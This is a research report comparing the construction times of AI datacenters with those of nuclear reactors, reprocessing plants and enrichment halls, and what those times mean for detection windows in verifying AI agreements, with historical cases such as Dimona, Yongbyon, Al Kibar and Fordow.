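# Construction speed of AI datacenters and nuclear facilities, and the time it leaves for detection

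## What a detection window is, and how it is measured

A facility's detection window is the time between the first sign of it that outsiders could see and the moment it has produced what they fear, such as enough plutonium for a bomb or a newly trained AI model. This window has tended to be long for nuclear plants because states usually needed years to build them, which gave foreign governments time to find out what was going on. AI companies build faster. In September 2024, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Tennessee, online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). If a site of that size can go up in four months, outsiders may have much less time to notice it, work out what it is for and respond, though the length of the window also depends on factors other than construction speed.

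### What the facilities do

In a nuclear reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat and neutrons, and some of those neutrons split more atoms, which keeps a chain reaction going. Uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorbs some of the other neutrons and then turns into plutonium. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium whatever the reactor is for, but the plutonium stays inside the intensely radioactive used fuel.

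At a reprocessing plant, operators dissolve the used fuel behind heavy shielding and chemically separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste.

An enrichment hall can produce material for a bomb without a reactor. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. The hall's centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders) raise that share step by step. Uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235 counts as highly enriched.

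An AI cluster is a large number of specialised chips wired together to work on a single computation. Developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting the numbers inside the model until it performs well, and then to run the finished model for users. Because chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the chip in Colossus. Another common measure is facility power, which is all the electricity a datacenter can draw, including for cooling, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 MW.

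### Noticing, interpreting, responding

Build time runs from the first site work to the first working operation. At that point the facility has normally not yet produced anything alarming. A reactor still has to irradiate its fuel, centrifuges have to spin for weeks or months, and a cluster has to get through a training run. This stretch is the running time. The detection window therefore consists of whatever build time remains after the first visible sign, plus the running time. (Sometimes a permit application or a large equipment order gives a site away before anyone breaks ground. Those extra months belong to the window too.)

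Observers have to do three things within the detection window, the first of which is to notice the site. With satellites, noticing it depends partly on the revisit time, the interval between two usable images of the same place, which can be longer in a cloudy season. The monthly detection chance is the probability that observers discover a still unknown site in a given month, by any means.

Then they must interpret what they have found, which can take longer than finding it. In Koopmanschap and Barten's example, a utility's electricity records show a datacenter drawing a steady 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, so the size of the load does not identify an AI cluster. Centrifuges are similarly ambiguous, since the same kind of machine can enrich uranium for a power station or for a weapon.

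Responding covers whatever governments do next, such as making a diplomatic protest, demanding an inspection or imposing sanctions. The time to respond ends when the measure takes effect, which may be long after the government announces it.

This three-way split predates concern about AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) points to a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the treaty that would limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Its drafters distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Work on AI verification often covers only some of these tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, explicitly treat detection as the endpoint and leave the response to others.

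What observers have left once they have done all three jobs is the response margin:

**response margin = (build time after the first visible sign + running time) − (time to notice + time to interpret + time to respond)**

Suppose a hypothetical plant needs 30 more months of construction after its first visible sign and then 12 months of running, which makes a detection window of 42 months. Observers need 30 months: 10 to notice the plant, 8 to understand it and 12 to respond. The margin is 42 − 30 = 12 months. If the builders instead finish 10 months after the first sign, the window shrinks to 22 months. The observers still need 30, so the margin is −8 months, meaning their response comes eight months too late.

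Finishing construction a month sooner reduces the margin by as much as a month's delay in a foreign ministry. Running time counts as much as build time, so a site that takes a few weeks to build but must then operate for two years gives outsiders more time than a plant that takes a year to build and delivers its product almost at once.

The formula adds the times for the three jobs, so it overstates the total time needed when the jobs overlap. For example, governments can draft sanctions while their analysts are still arguing about a photograph. Fast construction might also shorten the time to notice, if busy building sites are easier to spot than quiet ones, but only records of real sites can show whether they are.

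### How the IAEA sets its clock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world, has had to quantify a related problem. Its standard agreement with states calls for the "timely detection" of missing "significant quantities" of nuclear material but defines neither phrase. Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) reports that an expert advisory group proposed figures in 1977, and that the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The figures are still largely in use.

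A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022 edition) gives it as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the same as critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

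Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn material it already has into the finished metal parts of a bomb, excluding transport and final assembly. The IAEA's timeliness goals, its targets for how soon inspectors should discover that material has gone missing, loosely follow the conversion times. The goals in the glossary's 2001 edition apply to states where the IAEA has not been able to conclude that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. It may allow more time in other states.

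| Material the state already holds | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

In the top row, a state can make the parts in ten days but inspectors have a month to discover the loss, so they can meet their goal and still be about three weeks late. Cochran, a physicist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found the conversion time realistic because the Los Alamos laboratory must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. But his larger complaint is that even a month is far too short for diplomacy. Agency staff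 could not finish a report to the IAEA's governing board in that time, let alone get the matter to the UN Security Council. In terms of the response margin, the goal allows time to notice the loss but none for the steps that follow. The course slides of Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still list one month as the official goal for metal, alongside the statement that timely detection "is not possible".

Cochran also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Whether or not that factor is right, the length of the detection window depends heavily on how the finish is defined. A plant that produces 8 kg of plutonium a year would take twelve months to make the IAEA's significant quantity. If an eighth of that amount were enough, it would take about six weeks, and most of the detection window would disappear without any increase in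 construction speed.

The more serious limitation for a comparison with datacenters is that the IAEA's goals concern diverted material, not construction. They apply to a state that has declared its material and then removes some of it despite inspections. The IAEA's estimates of conversion times include no construction time, because they assume that every plant needed already exists, that the state has tested its processes, and that the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready.

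The goals also determine how often inspectors visit known sites, but they don't specify how quickly unknown sites should be found. An undeclared facility is one that its owner was obliged to report and did not, and in the IAEA's usage the term includes a facility still under construction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record and found that the older inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each case, outsiders discovered the weapons programme, or its government gave it up, before it had developed a weapon. Finding undeclared sites takes different skills from counting material, and inspectors rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

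The IAEA's definition of detection time has moved slightly closer to that of a detection window. In 2001, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 definition is "an estimate of the time available" for detecting a step on a state's path to bomb material, and such a path can include undeclared sites. The newer definition still gives no number for construction.

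### No significant quantity for AI

There is no agreed AI equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. The obvious candidate is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set no threshold, and the thresholds in the other four range from 10²² FLOP, at which monitoring would begin, to 10²⁷ FLOP, at which a ban would begin, a 100,000-fold difference. Lawmakers have also chosen different thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while a California bill that the governor vetoed used 10²⁶ FLOP.

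Counting chips gives no firmer answer. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Colossus, as Musk announced it, was over 6,000 times that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only "large-scale" AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

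These disagreements directly affect the running time. A cluster that would need 100 days to perform 10²⁷ operations passes 10²⁵ after one day. An observer worried about the larger model therefore has three months more for detection than one worried about the smaller model, who has little time beyond the build itself.

The right threshold will probably also change over time. Plutonium's physical properties are the same as in 1945, but better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect any threshold to need lowering. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the nuclear term "breakout time" for the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, but acknowledges that there is no international consensus yet on which capabilities would count as dangerous.

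Gan's model illustrates how a fixed detection deadline can become too long over time. Two rival powers agree to pause AI development, and the one that is behind secretly resumes. The leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the other catches up, so the delay in detection plus the delay in acting must be shorter than the catch-up time. The catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, but both sides keep adding chips, so it falls to 8.6 months if the cheating begins after one year and 5.7 months if it begins after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would meet a one-year standard but would be too late if the cheating began a year or more into the pause. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact months deserve little weight, but the catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows. The IAEA's detection goals are fixed and include no comparable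 shortening.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Comparing 122 days with the years that a reactor takes requires the same endpoints for both, and published figures seldom have them. "Start" can mean the decision to build, the order for equipment, the first digging or the first poured concrete. The IAEA asks states for preliminary information as soon as they decide to build, which may be long before there is anything to photograph. A company that fits chips into an existing hall avoids work that a company building on an empty field has to do, and its figure leaves out even more if it starts counting when the first racks arrive. Musk's phrase does not specify which start he meant or how much of this work the 122 days include.

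The end point is as hard to define as the start. A reactor's builders might choose the first chain reaction or full power, which can be many months apart, while a historian of weapons programmes might choose the first bomb. Hymans (2010) describes a change in how analysts judge when a country has become a nuclear-weapon state. They used to look for a nuclear explosion and now often look for a first significant quantity. Policymakers gradually adopted the change while dealing with particular diplomatic problems, without any authority deciding on it, and analysts still apply the two standards inconsistently.

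The matching error for AI would be to treat the day a cluster comes online as the day it has trained a dangerous model. If that day is compared with the day of a country's first bomb, the nuclear figure includes running time and weapons work while the AI figure includes neither, so the gap in construction speed looks wider than it is. A fair comparison measures both from first site work to first working operation. It adds running time separately, as months of irradiation or enrichment for a nuclear facility and months of training for an AI cluster.

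## How long reactors and reprocessing plants took to build, and when outsiders noticed

Reactors have taken from about a year to more than four decades to go from the start of construction to first operation. The slowest was Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, which its owner began building in 1973 and first operated in 2016. The sixteen power reactors that joined the grid between 2023 and 2025 took an average of 10.9 years to build, according to the latest annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report, cited in Green (2026), *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*. Excluding one outlier lowers the average to 9.1 years, which implies that the outlier took about 38. Reactors were built faster over the long run, with a median of 6.3 years for all those that had started up by March 2023 (Ritchie, *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?*).

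The nuclear industry usually measures build time from the first poured concrete to the first electricity on the grid. That leaves out the earlier clearing and digging, when satellite images could already show construction, so actual build times are somewhat longer.

### Why power reactors are slow and Hanford's was fast

Of the reactors connected in 2025, Zhangzhou 2 in China took 62 months to build and Rajasthan 7 in India took 163, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association, an industry body, links China's speed to standardised designs built in series. Flamanville 3 in France was among the slowest to build, at 204 months, according to Rosatom's *Nuclear Plants Improve Performance*.

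Much of the delay comes from licensing. A regulator has to approve the design and can tighten its requirements during construction. South Korea's Saeul 3 took nine years, which Patel (2026), in *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*, attributes partly to an interruption in national nuclear policy and partly to reinforcement required by newer safety rules. The containment, a thick shell meant to hold radioactive material in after an accident, adds years of heavy construction and inspection. Owners also have to borrow billions before they can sell any electricity, and work stops when money or political support runs out. The World Nuclear Association reports that most reactors under construction for more than ten years went through such a suspension. Gregory, a commentator quoted in the construction magazine ENR, calls the delays simply "bureaucratic and managerial".

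A government that wants only plutonium can avoid most of this. It needs no turbines or grid connection, it can run the reactor at low temperature and pressure, and in a secret programme it answers to no outside regulator. The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the first full-scale reactor of this kind. It was a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held uranium, and water from the Columbia River flowed through them to cool it.

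The U.S. Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) puts the start of construction in October 1943 and the first chain reaction on 26 September 1944, just under a year later. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor* gives a start date of 7 June 1943, which makes the build time nearly 16 months. The earlier date probably includes preparatory work on the site. If so, it is the better date to use when measuring build time from the first site work.

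Simplicity only partly explains this speed. Hanford also had some 45,000 construction workers on its payroll in mid-1944, and its recruiters interviewed more than 262,000 people to keep the numbers up. A country with fewer engineers and less industry may need several times as long to build a much smaller reactor, as Israel, North Korea and Syria later did. Some plutonium-producing reactors are also more complex. China's CFR-600, for example, is a fast breeder, a power reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes. According to *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025), China began building the first of two units in 2017, and a specialist reported in December 2023 that it had started operating. That is about six years, close to the median for ordinary reactors.

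### Dimona

Israel built its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* traces the project to a secret agreement between the two countries in 1957, and work on the site began around the start of 1958.

American spy planes photographed the site that same year, but nobody in Washington interpreted the pictures correctly. Declassified documents in Cohen and Burr (2015), *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, show that the US government first learned of the nuclear project in summer 1960, when an American corporate official mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv. Israeli officials had told the embassy that the site was a textile plant, and later called it a metallurgical research installation. In November, the American embassy in Paris sent a telegram about a scientist named Gomberg, who had visited Israel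 as a guest of its atomic energy commission and left believing the country had a secret nuclear project. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* reproduces the telegram.

In December 1960, about halfway through Dimona's construction, an American intelligence committee correctly reported that the site would include a reprocessing plant and that its purpose was weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found no other American intelligence report that stated this so firmly. Later reports were less confident and treated the question of reprocessing as open until the late 1960s, by which time Israel was on the threshold of having a bomb.

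That same December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was peaceful and would take another four years, as the journalist Walter Pincus recalls in a column that a blog carried under the title *walter pincus is only american* (2015). The reactor started up three years later, in December 1963.

Three years was a long warning compared with the later cases, and the United States did act on it. *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by Cohen and Burr, describes how President Kennedy insisted on periodic inspections. Two American scientists toured Dimona in May 1961, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Visit to Israel by U. M. Staebler and J. W. Croach, Jr* (1961) records what they saw. Neither they nor later teams found the underground reprocessing plant. Israel secretly assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war,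 according to an article excerpted by the history site Bunk. That was more than six years after the correct report. Dimona is therefore poor evidence that more warning would have changed the outcome, since the Americans had plenty of time and the inspections they chose didn't stop the programme.

### Yongbyon's reactor

North Korea began building a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, around 1980. It is called the 5 MW reactor after its planned electrical output, but it produces about 25 MW of heat, and the heat output determines how much plutonium it can make. The design uses graphite and natural uranium, so North Korea could fuel it from its own mines without buying enriched uranium abroad.

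An American satellite photographed the reactor under construction in April 1982. By 1984 analysts could see enough of the layout to recognise a graphite reactor of a type well suited to making plutonium. Roughly a quarter of the build time was left when the Americans identified the type. The reactor had its first chain reaction in August 1985 and began regular operation in early 1986.

The response took much longer. Under Soviet pressure, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, which obliged it to accept inspections, but the inspectors did not arrive until 1992. They soon found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. In October 1994, after a crisis that came close to war, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in exchange for oil and two power reactors. This was twelve and a half years after the first satellite photograph, and the reactor had been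 running for about eight years. By then its used fuel held enough plutonium for several bombs. Although it came late, the freeze kept North Korea from separating that plutonium until 2003.

### Al Kibar

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar is the closest thing on record to a test of how late outsiders can notice a large undeclared facility. Syria should have reported the reactor under its inspection agreement with the IAEA, but built it in the desert near the Euphrates, in Deir ez-Zor province, without declaring it.

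In April 2008, American intelligence officials told Congress and the press that they believed Syria and North Korea had begun to cooperate on nuclear matters in the late 1990s and that construction at the site had started in 2001. They had suspected a nuclear link between the two countries for years before they knew of any building. By 2005 they had narrowed the search to the Deir ez-Zor region, and they then found a large, unexplained structure in satellite images. They could not tell what it was, because from above it was a plain box with none of the features by which analysts normally recognise a reactor. It also had no obvious defences or power lines to suggest it was important.

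Analysts confirmed what the building was from photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside it, which Israel obtained and shared with Washington in the spring of 2007. They showed a reactor vessel and an arrangement of openings on top of it that closely resembled Yongbyon's. Once the analysts knew what the building was, they could trace its construction back to the beginning in older images. The site had been visible for about six years before anyone outside understood what it was.

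By then the reactor was almost finished, and the officials judged that it could have started up as early as August 2007. Counting from mid-2001, about 95% of the build time had passed before the reactor was correctly identified.

The Americans and Israelis disagreed about what to do with the few months that remained. American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no reprocessing plant in Syria and no sign of work on a bomb. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the site and proposed instead to expose it publicly and press Syria through diplomacy. Israel feared that diplomacy would give Syria time to load the fuel, after which an attack might scatter radioactive material along the Euphrates. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

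Israel had roughly eleven months before the reactor could have produced a significant quantity of plutonium, since a reactor of this size would have needed about another year of running. It had almost no time before the start-up date, which mattered more to anyone planning an air strike. If the photographs had arrived half a year later, the plutonium would still have been many months away, but Israel would have lost the easiest way to prevent it, which was to bomb the reactor before it started.

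The legal response was far slower than the military one. Syria cleared the ruins and put a new building over them within months. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, and in May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board referred the case the following month to the UN Security Council, which took no action. If Israel had waited for this process, the reactor would have been running for almost four years.

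The dates for Al Kibar come mostly from the two governments that had an interest in the strike. The IAEA's conclusion supports their account of what the building was, but does not independently establish when their analysts first became suspicious of it.

### Reprocessing plants

A plutonium bomb requires a reprocessing plant as well as a reactor, and Hanford set the early speed record for building both. Its first reprocessing plant began operating in December 1944, about a year and a half after construction started, and Hanford sent its first plutonium to the Los Alamos laboratory in February 1945.

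North Korea began building its reprocessing plant, which it calls the Radiochemical Laboratory, near the Yongbyon reactor around 1985. American satellites had detected the building by 1987, and by 1989 US officials were confident enough of its purpose to brief their allies. North Korea later told inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium there in 1990. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more than once, and probably more than it had declared. When the agency's director, Hans Blix, visited in May 1992, much of the equipment was still missing. A plant of this kind can therefore begin to produce some plutonium well before it looks complete.

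At the opposite extreme, Japan declared its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, from the start, so outsiders had nothing to discover. *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, reports that construction began in 1993 and was planned to finish in 1997. The panel, a group of independent nuclear experts, blames the delay partly on the operator's lack of expertise. Tests in 2006–2008 exposed trouble with vitrification, which turns the liquid waste into glass. Japan adopted new safety standards after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the operator spent years satisfying the regulator about earthquake safety.

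The Rokkasho reprocessing plant was still unfinished in late 2026. Its operator had postponed completion 27 times, and the official deadline was the end of March 2027. The prefecture's governor said in May 2026 that the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insisted that the deadline stood, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). In September, nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) still described the reprocessing policy as lacking a clear path forward.

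Rokkasho has been under construction for 33 years so far, but it took only about 13 to reach first working operation. In tests from 2006 to 2008, the plant separated several tonnes of plutonium from real spent fuel. The two decades since then have gone to repairs and licensing. The 13-year figure is therefore the relevant build time for an inspector worried about plutonium, and the longer one matters only to an electricity company waiting for its fuel service.

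### How long a finished plant must run

As a rule of thumb, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a full day. The time to make one significant quantity, 8 kg, is then:

**days at full power = 8,000 g ÷ (0.9 g × heat output in MW)**

This comes to about 36 days at the B Reactor's designed 250 MW, and 356 days at 25 MW, the approximate output of Yongbyon and probably of Al Kibar. The real times are longer because no reactor runs at full power without a break. The B Reactor started up in September 1944 but did not reach full power until February 1945, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *B Reactor*. Yongbyon's reactor has often stood idle for months at a time.

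The used fuel then has to cool, usually for several months, before workers can safely process it. If a reprocessing plant is ready, a reasonable estimate for a small reactor is about a year and a half from start-up to the first 8 kg of separated plutonium.

A large reprocessing plant adds little to the running time of a plutonium programme. Almost all of that time is spent running the reactor, and it depends on the reactor's size. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports that the operator expects to extract 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year from fiscal 2030. At the later rate, the plant would separate a significant quantity about every 22 hours. The reactors at Dimona, Yongbyon and Al Kibar were all small, so outsiders had about a year more than they would have had with a reactor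 on Hanford's scale.

### Did slow construction give early warning?

If slow construction reliably gave early warning, outsiders would have identified these sites while much of the build time remained. The table lists the four sites that their owners tried to keep secret or did not announce. The shares are approximate because they depend on approximate start dates.

| Facility | Work began | First outside notice | Correct identification | First operation | Share of build time gone at identification |
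|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor | Early 1958 | 1958 (photographs); summer 1960 (nuclear project) | December 1960 | December 1963 | About 50% |
| Yongbyon reactor | About 1980 | April 1982 | 1984 | August 1985 | About 75% |
| Radiochemical Laboratory | About 1985 | By 1987 | 1987–1989 | 1990 | 40–80% |
| Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | About 2005–2006 | Spring 2007 | Never; ready about August 2007 | About 95% |

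In every case outsiders identified the facility before it began operating, so slow construction did leave time for some warning. The warning ranged from three years at Dimona to a few months at Al Kibar. Construction time can't explain the difference, since all three reactors took between five and a half and a little over six years to build. The difference came from how soon someone with inside knowledge talked or supplied a photograph, and how recognisable the building was from above. Better technology did not bring earlier identification either. Al Kibar, the most recent case, was recognised closest to first operation, even though good commercial satellite images were available by then.

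Outsiders correctly identified Dimona almost three years after the first site work, Yongbyon after about four years and Al Kibar after nearly six. If each government had matched Hanford's 16 months of construction and then run its reactor for a year, it would have had a significant quantity of plutonium in its fuel after 28 months, before outsiders identified any of the three. Outsiders would probably have had no warning if construction had been that fast, though slow construction did not guarantee early warning.

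That calculation assumes that a faster project would have taken just as long to recognise. It might have been recognised sooner, because building faster takes more workers, deliveries and housing. Hanford had tens of thousands of workers, yet neither Germany nor Japan is known to have identified it during the war. But neither country had satellites, and the United States controlled its own airspace, so Hanford is weak evidence that a crash programme could stay hidden today.

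Analysts can use satellite images to date construction after the fact. Rosatom's newsletter mentions that nobody announced the first concrete pour at Shidao Bay 1, a Chinese power reactor, so analysts worked out the start date from satellite images. That is much easier than finding an unknown reactor, because they already knew where it was and what it was. Images of Al Kibar from 2001 were useful in the same way, but only six years later.

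### The sites that nobody found

These four cases are biased evidence because they include only plants that outsiders eventually found. If other plants have stayed secret, the true average time to identification is longer than the cases suggest, and there is no way to calculate how much longer from the discovered sites alone.

Baker faces the same difficulty in his review of inspection systems. The strongest version of the IAEA's system, which gives inspectors wider access and more information than the older one, has "zero known major failures", but an undetected violation would leave the same record as perfect compliance. Baker also notes that there have been only a few known attempts at serious violations, so even a mediocre system might have caught them all.

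Few older sites are likely to be missing from this record. Countries that make plutonium for a weapon often end up testing one, and secrets also come out when governments fall, officials defect or archives open. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them, and Iraq's hidden programme came to light after its defeat in 1991. A reactor could have run for decades without any of this happening, but that would be unusual. Recent sites are more likely to be missing, because there has been less time for anyone to reveal them. If it took as long to identify as Al Kibar did, an undeclared plant started five years ago would still be unidentified today.

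The sample also leaves out projects that other governments stopped before construction began. South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, but gave it up in 1976 under American pressure. The Americans noticed that project while it was still a contract, an earlier stage than for any site in the table. The known cases therefore omit some of the earliest detections as well as the worst failures to detect. They show that a state can build a reactor for six years before outsiders recognise it, but not how often that happens.

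## How long uranium enrichment halls took to build, and when outsiders noticed

An enrichment hall is more like an AI cluster than a reactor is. It holds thousands of identical machines in rows, and operators can start one group while workers are still installing the next. Like chips, centrifuges arrive finished and can go in almost any clean hall with a firm floor, whereas workers have to build a reactor around its core. An enrichment hall can therefore look like a warehouse from above.

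A centrifuge hall can use far less electricity than a large AI datacenter. Analysts measure a hall's capacity in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. Older centrifuges use roughly 200 kilowatt-hours per SWU and modern ones about 50. In 2010 North Korea showed visitors a hall that its engineers rated at 8,000 SWU a year. At 200 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it would draw about 180 kW, enough to run about 180 AI chips at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of roughly 1 kW per chip. Colossus, with 100,000 chips, needs at least 100 MW, more than 500 times as much. Someone studying the power grid would have a fair chance of noticing Colossus but almost no chance of noticing the centrifuge hall.

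### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's first large enrichment plant took about as long to build as a reactor. Iran began work at Natanz around 2000 and put the main halls underground. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that the site was nuclear, and IAEA inspectors first went there in February 2003. The main plant began enriching uranium in February 2007 (IAEA 2009), four and a half years after the group's announcement. Part of that gap came from Iran suspending much of its enrichment work between late 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments.

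Production also started slowly. By November 2008, after 21 months, the plant had produced 839 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. At an enrichment of about 3.5%, that gas contained some 20 kg of uranium-235, little more than a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. Iran had bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, and its engineers then took twenty years to get a plant working.

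Iran built a second, smaller plant in tunnels at Fordow, near Qom. It said work began in the second half of 2007, but outside estimates are earlier. Brannan (2009), in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, compared commercial satellite images and placed the start between January 2006 and June 2007. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that the IAEA's images showed digging as early as 2002–2004, then steady work from 2006.

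The early digging at Fordow may have had nothing to do with uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009), a Washington think tank, suggested that Iran chose the site later, from its military's many existing tunnels. If so, an analyst who studied the 2004 pictures could not have recognised an enrichment plant, because Iran had not yet decided to put one there. The detection window is hard to date when a site is visible years before it has a recognisable purpose.

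The Federation of American Scientists reports that American, French and British intelligence agencies had known of Fordow for several years before the public heard of it. Iran acknowledged the plant in a letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant*, and the three governments announced it days later. Inspectors arrived in late October. They found a plant in an advanced stage of construction, with equipment in place to support up to 3,000 centrifuges but no nuclear material, according to World Nuclear News' *Safeguards frustration*.

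Fordow began enriching uranium in December 2011, between four and a half and almost six years after work on the plant began. The public learned of it about halfway through that period. Enrichment might well have started sooner if the plant had stayed secret, because Iran revised its plans for it more than once after the exposure.

### The hall at Yongbyon, 2009–10

North Korea fitted out a centrifuge hall in about nineteen months, in the middle of its best-known nuclear site, and outsiders missed it.

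North Korea built its enrichment hall at Yongbyon inside an existing building, which had housed the production line for the reactor's metal fuel rods. Siegfried Hecker, an American metallurgist and former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had walked through the building in February 2008 to check that North Korea had disabled the line. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and an American technical team. *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) reports that his hosts said they had started construction that same month and finished a few days before his next visit, on 12 November 2010.

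On that visit, Hecker looked down from an observation deck into two bays, each about 50 metres long and tightly lined with centrifuges from end to end. The chief process engineer said there were 2,000 of them in six cascades. A cascade is a group of centrifuges connected by pipes, so that the gas becomes a little more enriched as it passes through. Hecker had expected a "couple of dozen" machines, according to Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010).

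North Korea was also building a small power reactor at Yongbyon, which it said it had begun on 31 July 2010. By the time of Hecker's visit in November, there was a pit about 40 by 50 metres across and 7 metres deep. Analysts had already found the pit in satellite images, so they needed at most three and a half months to detect it. They could view the centrifuge hall with the same satellites, but the work there was indoors, and the images showed only a long building with a blue roof.

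North Korea had not kept the programme secret. It admitted to enrichment work in June 2009, and in September it wrote to the UN Security Council that its experiments had succeeded and were entering their "completion phase". In *Return trip to North Korea*, his slides for a talk in late November 2010, Hecker (2010) quotes an official's complaint: "No one believed us when we announced this in 2009". North Korean staff at Yongbyon revealed the hall in early November 2010, when they mentioned it to Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, who seems to have persuaded the foreign ministry to let Hecker see it.

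It is less certain how much of this was first working operation and how much was only installation. Hecker's hosts insisted that the hall was enriching uranium, and he saw nothing inconsistent with that, but he could not check. He also thought that cascades of this size normally take much longer to bring into full operation, so either the hall was not yet running properly or its staff had practised somewhere else. Hecker worried most that North Korea had another hall of equal or greater capacity, making bomb material.

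The nineteen months also exclude most of the work. Hecker believed that North Korea started on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s and sped up in the 1990s, when it began dealing with Khan. North Korean specialists trained at Khan's laboratory, and buyers obtained materials through companies in China. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025) describes the bargain with Khan as centrifuges in exchange for missiles, and mentions customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s. The United States had detected enough of this to accuse North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme. Outsiders could therefore tell from the years of preparation that a programme existed, but not which building to watch.

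### Kangson

North Korea probably built another enrichment hall at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. The large building appears half-built in a 2002 satellite image, and Lewis and Lair list it as complete in 2003. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California first identified it publicly in 2018, fifteen years later.

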